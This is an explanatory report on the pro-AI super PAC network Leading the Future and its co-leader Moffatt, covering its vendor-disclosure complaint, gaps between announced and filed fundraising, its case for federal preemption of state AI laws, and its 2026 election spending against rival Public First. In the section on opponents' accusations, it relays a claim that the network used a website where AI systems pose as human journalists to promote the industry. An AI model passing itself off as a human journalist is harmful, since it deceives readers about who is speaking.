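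A committee does not normally have to list its vendor's subcontractors. The FEC has let committees leave them out when the vendor is a separate business, negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge do not meet these conditions and exist to hide who does the work. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they follow the law. The evidence for concealment is circumstantial but fairly strong, but the complaint could still fail because three commissioners in an earlier case took a narrower view of when committees must report subcontractors.

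The complaint names Vlasto, as Think Big's treasurer, but not Moffatt. It still matters for Moffatt's record because the reports on Lantern and Summit Ridge don't show whether Targeted Victory has done any of the work. In 2012, anyone could look up what Romney's campaign had paid Targeted Victory, even if the labels were confusing.

A donor who wants privacy can give to Build American AI instead. The nonprofit may run advertisements that name a candidate and judge their record on AI. According to NOTUS, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised. Election spending cannot be most of its work, and it must report any direct spending on federal campaign advertisements to the FEC. When the group launched in October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported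 that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring.

Public First, by contrast, raises money through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which passes some of it to three super PACs. Those super PACs report the nonprofit as the donor. Anthropic has announced its own gifts to the nonprofit, but other donors can stay anonymous. Voters can therefore learn more about who funds Leading the Future's election advertising than about who funds Public First's.

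### $125 million announced, $50 million filed

In January 2026 the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash. Leading the Future's FEC filing for the same months showed $50.3 million raised. Think Big and American Mission received another $750,000 directly from Conway and from a company linked to Lonsdale. The filings don't account for the other $74 million or so of the announced total.

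Pledges probably explain most of the $74 million gap. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz together gave $25 million in 2025, and they and their firm gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If the network counted both 2026 sums as money already raised, they account for $50 million of the gap.

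The other $24 million may have gone to Build American AI or to state committees. The federal super PACs ended the year with $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), so about $20 million of the announced $70 million must have been elsewhere. The network has not published a breakdown showing where the money went.

The Brockmans never made their second payment. In June 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. Some employees had criticised his donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Brockman had said in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

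Leading the Future could carry on without his money for a while. It sent $10 million more to each of its two main affiliates in the second quarter and still had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter, as Hashim and Irwin pointed out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

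The announced totals remained well above those in the filings. In April the network claimed more than $140 million, when Leading the Future had reported about $75 million. But the Campaign Legal Center and Koltai both say FEC records show $125 million. The Campaign Legal Center lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, plus $50 million from their firm. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, puts the two men and the firm at $50 million combined, which fits the totals in the periodic reports. The $125 million figure seems to count the same $50 million twice.

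### Anger in the White House

Journalists initially expected the network to agree on most things with David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. But by October 2025 the White House was unhappy with the donations to Leading the Future, according to an NBC News report described in Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. The network supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and Vlasto had worked for Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Andreessen and Brockman also backed Trump financially, so the White House could see its own supporters' money as helping its opponents.

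The dispute was therefore more about party than AI policy. A network that wants Congress to pass a national law has good reason to court both parties, but Moffatt's long Republican career evidently did not reassure the White House about the network's work with Democrats.

In March 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced a rival nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, with a claimed $100 million. Sacks welcomed it. Almost three months later, Transformer could find no record that the group had spent anything on elections. Its main output was social media posts and a YouTube video with 15 views.

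### The case for one national law

Moffatt argued for federal preemption in joint statements with Vlasto. The two men were speaking for the network, so the statements may not include everything Moffatt thinks.

At the launch they told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wanted to slow the deployment of AI, keep workers from benefiting, and "erect a patchwork of regulation." The worry about a patchwork is reasonable, because a company that sells one AI model across the country could face fifty sets of definitions, reporting duties and penalties. Small companies would find this harder than large ones. The joint statements include no estimate of how much this costs in practice.

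Moffatt and Vlasto made a somewhat different complaint about Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws. They said his legislation would "handcuff not only New York's, but the entire country's ability to lead". This is probably their better argument. A developer can't easily build a separate model for New York, so people in the other 49 states may end up with rules made by legislators they never elected. But this reasoning also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a company that meets the strictest state's rules will often meet the other states' rules too.

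In reply, Bores told NOTUS that the donors wanted "unbridled control" over the workforce, education and utility bills, which does not answer the point about conflicting laws.

A better reply is that Congress has not passed a national law to replace the state ones. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed as part of a larger bill. It would have blocked state rules without creating federal safety rules. The Senate removed it after opposition from both parties, and another attempt to limit state laws failed that year. NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws.

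Opponents also warn that people could lose legal protections in the meantime. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page against the network, accuses its donors of trying to ban every state AI law, including those that protect children from sexual abuse and punish identity fraud. Whether preemption would go that far depends on the exceptions Congress writes into it. Moffatt and Vlasto could answer much of this criticism by listing the state laws they would keep and the federal rules they would accept, but their statements are not that specific.

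Their other argument is about jobs and China. In January 2026 they wrote that leadership in AI "will define economic growth, national security, and America's role in the global economy". The launch release included a promise to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Their reasoning seems to be that strict rules delay new AI systems, Chinese companies gain from the delay, and Americans then lose jobs and security.

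The statements give little evidence for any of these steps. The release itself described hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI infrastructure every year, and California passed several AI laws during the same boom. State regulation had evidently not stopped investment, although stricter laws might. Faster deployment could also eliminate jobs if companies use AI to replace workers. When advocacy groups asked Democrats in April 2026 to refuse the network's support, they listed threats to jobs among voters' worries.

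Even if Moffatt is right about China, his argument supports light regulation, not federal law over state law, because a strict federal rule would delay a new model just as much as a strict state one. Critics suspect that light regulation is what the network really wants. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC that opposes candidates who support it.

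Still, both networks say they accept some safeguards. In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto said they would back candidates who support a national framework that "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". Public First wants tighter rules, but it disagrees with Moffatt and Vlasto most clearly over preemption, which it opposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called federal preemption of state rules "too blunt". Congress could meet much of that objection by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, but companies would still face the differing state laws that Moffatt wants to end.

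None of these joint statements mentions alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) or the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The phrase about protecting users and families is too vague to show whether Moffatt had either in mind. Brockman, a donor, has written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", but this is not evidence of Moffatt's own views.

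## What Leading the Future did in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future put much of its early money into primaries for open seats. Few people vote in House primaries, those who do may know little about the candidates, and in a safe district the dominant party's nominee usually wins in November. Texas had many open-seat primaries in 2026 because of retirements and new district lines. American Mission, the network's Republican arm, concentrated on them, according to the Texas Tribune.

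One of them was the race to succeed Michael McCaul, where American Mission backed Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. It paid about $372,000 to air an advertisement that presented him as a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". The advertisement did not mention AI, though it did cite his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". By late February the group had spent about $747,000 on Gober. It paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, and he won the nomination.

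Leading the Future's network had good reason to avoid talking to voters about AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in priority. The Associated Press reported that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries mostly promised to fight Trump and "only occasionally alluded to their industries". Public First's super PACs, which want stricter AI rules, also ran advertisements that didn't mention AI.

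Unlike most viewers, candidates know who paid for the ads supporting them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told the Texas Tribune that candidates typically take note of who spends on their behalf, and that other politicians may be afraid of angering the industry. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, described a simpler plan to elect "kindred spirits" who already agreed with the industry, though he added that new members may not have much influence on policy. His account fits Texas well. Jessica Steinmann, who received about $511,000 in advertising, already had a section on her website about cutting regulation to beat China in AI. The drawback of this approach is that electing such candidates doesn't show that voters chose a national AI law.

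### The first primary wins

By the spring of 2026 the network was claiming victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. "Our recent success across other primaries has allowed us to expand our footprint," Moffatt told Fox News, in one of his few statements on AI without Vlasto. He said the network's candidates understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". The network was pledging $1.5 million for three more Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa.

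The claim of success was fair but somewhat overstated. Fox News credited the network with spending $1.4 million on four Texans who won or reached a runoff, including Tom Sell. But according to the Texas Tribune, American Mission spent nothing on Sell until after the first round, when it spent about $579,000. Its spending on the other three comes to almost exactly $1.4 million. Sell had reached the runoff without its help, with more than double the vote of any rival.

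In Illinois, the network spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic House primary. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, reported that the two industries together spent nearly $20 million there and mostly lost. Crypto groups accounted for most of those losses. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $12.8 million of failed spending in just two Illinois races to crypto groups, so that headline was harsher on Moffatt's network than its results deserved.

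### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was the network's main target. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those duties are modest for companies of that size, so Moffatt and Vlasto exaggerated when they said his legislation would "handcuff" the country.

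Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, and Public First defended him. The network opposes preemption and wants to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and make developers tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races and Defending Our Values for Republican ones. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the affiliated nonprofit $40 million, and Sledge reports that Anthropic ruled out using its money on elections. But Axios found in the filings that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's condition covered all its gifts, that money came from other donors.

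Published figures for the race differ because they count different groups. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total of roughly $23 million. Sledge puts the total for the same two networks at $21.3 million. Sledge's figure includes spending both for and against Bores, so it is more than double the amount spent to defeat him.

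Subtracting $8.1 million from Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First. Jobs and Democracy received about $13.3 million from its affiliates in the quarter of the primary, so the lower figure is plausible as a count of its direct spending. The higher figure may include money that Public First gave to other groups supporting Bores. Rogelberg's $19 million covers pro-safety super PACs in general, not only Public First's. Outside spending on all the candidates passed $40 million. Michael Bloomberg, Moffatt's former boss at New York's City Hall, gave $10 million to support Micah Lasher.

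Lasher won in June with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". By October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin noted. Leading the Future had by then spent 29 percent of its election money on this race, in which the top two candidates both supported AI regulation.

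Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, argued that the attack had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin is hardly neutral, and Public First's millions were also raising Bores's profile, so the backlash doesn't explain all of his gains. The claim that Leading the Future beat Bores is no better supported, because observers had expected Lasher to win. Vlasto didn't take credit for the result and said only that the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

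The network may still have gained something from its spending. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. In this case the signal was that the industry will go after anyone who leads a push for regulation without its input. Lasher's victory doesn't undermine that warning, because he had only co-sponsored the legislation that Bores led. But politicians also saw Public First outspend the attackers. In the same week's primaries, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over his AI transparency bill and denounced AI super PACs, won his race for the state Senate.

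### The general election

The network became much more cautious after New York. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races while holding $34 million across its committees. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of all AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centre construction. Some of the network's late choices are hard to reconcile with its purpose, such as the $200,000 it spent on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

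*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The largest amount was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. American Mission shared the cost with Building the Future, a pro-data-centre super PAC in the same network. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent.

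These figures are hard to reconcile. If the whole $4.8 million was spent on the general election, nearly half the money went to one competitive race alone. Some of the $4.8 million may have been spent earlier in the year, or analysts may have rated South Carolina as safe for Republicans. Gage found only $3.2 million for Graham in FEC records and attributes the larger figure to press reports.

Two of the candidates from the spring also lost. American Mission spent $590,428 on Flint, who lost by about six points in a Montana district that Fox News had described as reliably Republican when Moffatt announced the network's support. Laurie Buckhout, whose North Carolina primary was one of the early victories, lost by about three. Gage concludes that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but she also credits it with Jared Moskowitz's win in Florida, which Sataua lists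 among the most competitive races. Counting that race, the network won one in four of its competitive general-election races.

All four winners were Democrats, in a year when the party gained more than 40 House seats. The Democrats Public First backed also won, while its Republicans mostly lost. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result much better than which side of the AI industry had paid for the advertisements. Neither network can take much credit for the November results, and their losses don't prove that voters were judging AI policy.

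A win rate doesn't show whether a network's spending changed any results. A network that backed 90 certain winners and lost all ten of its close races would still have a 90 percent win rate, despite having changed no results. White examined the crypto network Fairshake, which claimed 86 wins in 93 races. By her count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and ten of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losing candidates. Money for a safe incumbent may still buy goodwill, but the incumbent's victory is not evidence that it did.

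### Who outspent whom

The totals for the year are also easy to misread. The smallest total in the table comes from Hashim and Irwin, who counted only Leading the Future and its affiliates. CNBC (2026) counted the two biggest groups before many of the primaries had taken place.

| Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hashim and Irwin | Leading the Future's network, to mid-October | $28.4 million |
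| CNBC | The two biggest groups, to the end of June | At least $44 million |
| Sledge | Both main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Gage | All AI-focused super PACs, to November 6 | $72.3 million |
| Sataua | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders | Over $180 million |

The last row shows money given rather than spent, and it covers donors on both sides. It may include the $50 million that the Campaign Legal Center seems to have counted twice in its complaint to the FEC.

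Gage's total, taken from a tracker run by Transformer, is the most useful because she divides it by side. Groups on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour more safeguards spent $44.4 million, about 60 percent more. The first figure is probably too low, since it is smaller than the sum Hashim and Irwin gave for Leading the Future's network three weeks earlier. The network had spent $23.5 million by June, according to an OpenSecrets count published by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Adding the roughly $10 million from the general election gives about $33 million, still well below the other side's spending.

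That is a remarkable outcome for a network whose large fund was supposed to frighten opponents. But much of Public First's money also came from an AI company and its staff, so this was not simply a contest between industry and the public. The count leaves out issue advertising by nonprofits such as Build American AI, and including it could narrow the gap.

### Delaware companies, influencers and a news site

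The Campaign Legal Center had filed a complaint about Lantern and Summit Ridge, the super PACs' two main vendors, and the sums involved grew during the campaign. By late October, The Intercept was reporting that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network did not respond to The Intercept. It is still unclear from the reported payments whether the companies are connected to Moffatt or Targeted Victory.

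The other accusations come mainly from opponents. QuitGPT, which runs a boycott of ChatGPT, cites a Wired report in accusing the network of paying TikTok influencers to stoke fear of an AI arms race with China. The network openly makes a similar argument, so the main question is whether viewers knew the influencers were paid.

QuitGPT also accuses the network of funding Acutus, a website on which AI systems pose as human journalists and promote the industry. It cites an article in Model Republic, whose headline makes the weaker claim that the super PAC appears to use the site. QuitGPT's third allegation is that the network ran a fake Twitter account, "Jonathan Doomer", to make AI safety activists look violent. It bases this on a post by The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

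QuitGPT includes no response from the network to these accusations and does not name Moffatt or his firm in them. The influencer campaign resembles Targeted Victory's work for Meta against TikTok, but a similar method is not evidence that the same people were involved. As co-leader, Moffatt would share responsibility for anything the network paid for, whether or not he arranged it.

### Donors' regrets and the next campaign

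Before election day, Greg Brockman backed out of further donations to the network, and a spokesman for Ron Conway said that Conway regretted ever giving it money, Hashim and Irwin reported. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Townhall went further with its headline, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*.

After the results, the network told Politico that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares", according to Gage. It had just over $20 million left, enough to continue but far less than it started with. Moffatt remains its co-leader.

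### Federal preemption after the midterms

Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. In March the White House had urged it to override those that "impose undue burdens", but Republican leaders showed little interest in passing federal rules to accompany an override, the Texas Tribune reported. By October Hashim and Irwin thought that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become politically untenable.

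Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI systems: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. Because the proposals would not override stronger state laws, companies would still have to follow New York's RAISE Act where it was stricter.

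Rogelberg wrote in June that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future. This is true of federal rules, but if Congress passes nothing, every state law also stays in place. The network's best remaining chance may be for President Trump to demand preemption in return for signing one of these bills. They would normally need his signature, and his White House wants state laws overridden.
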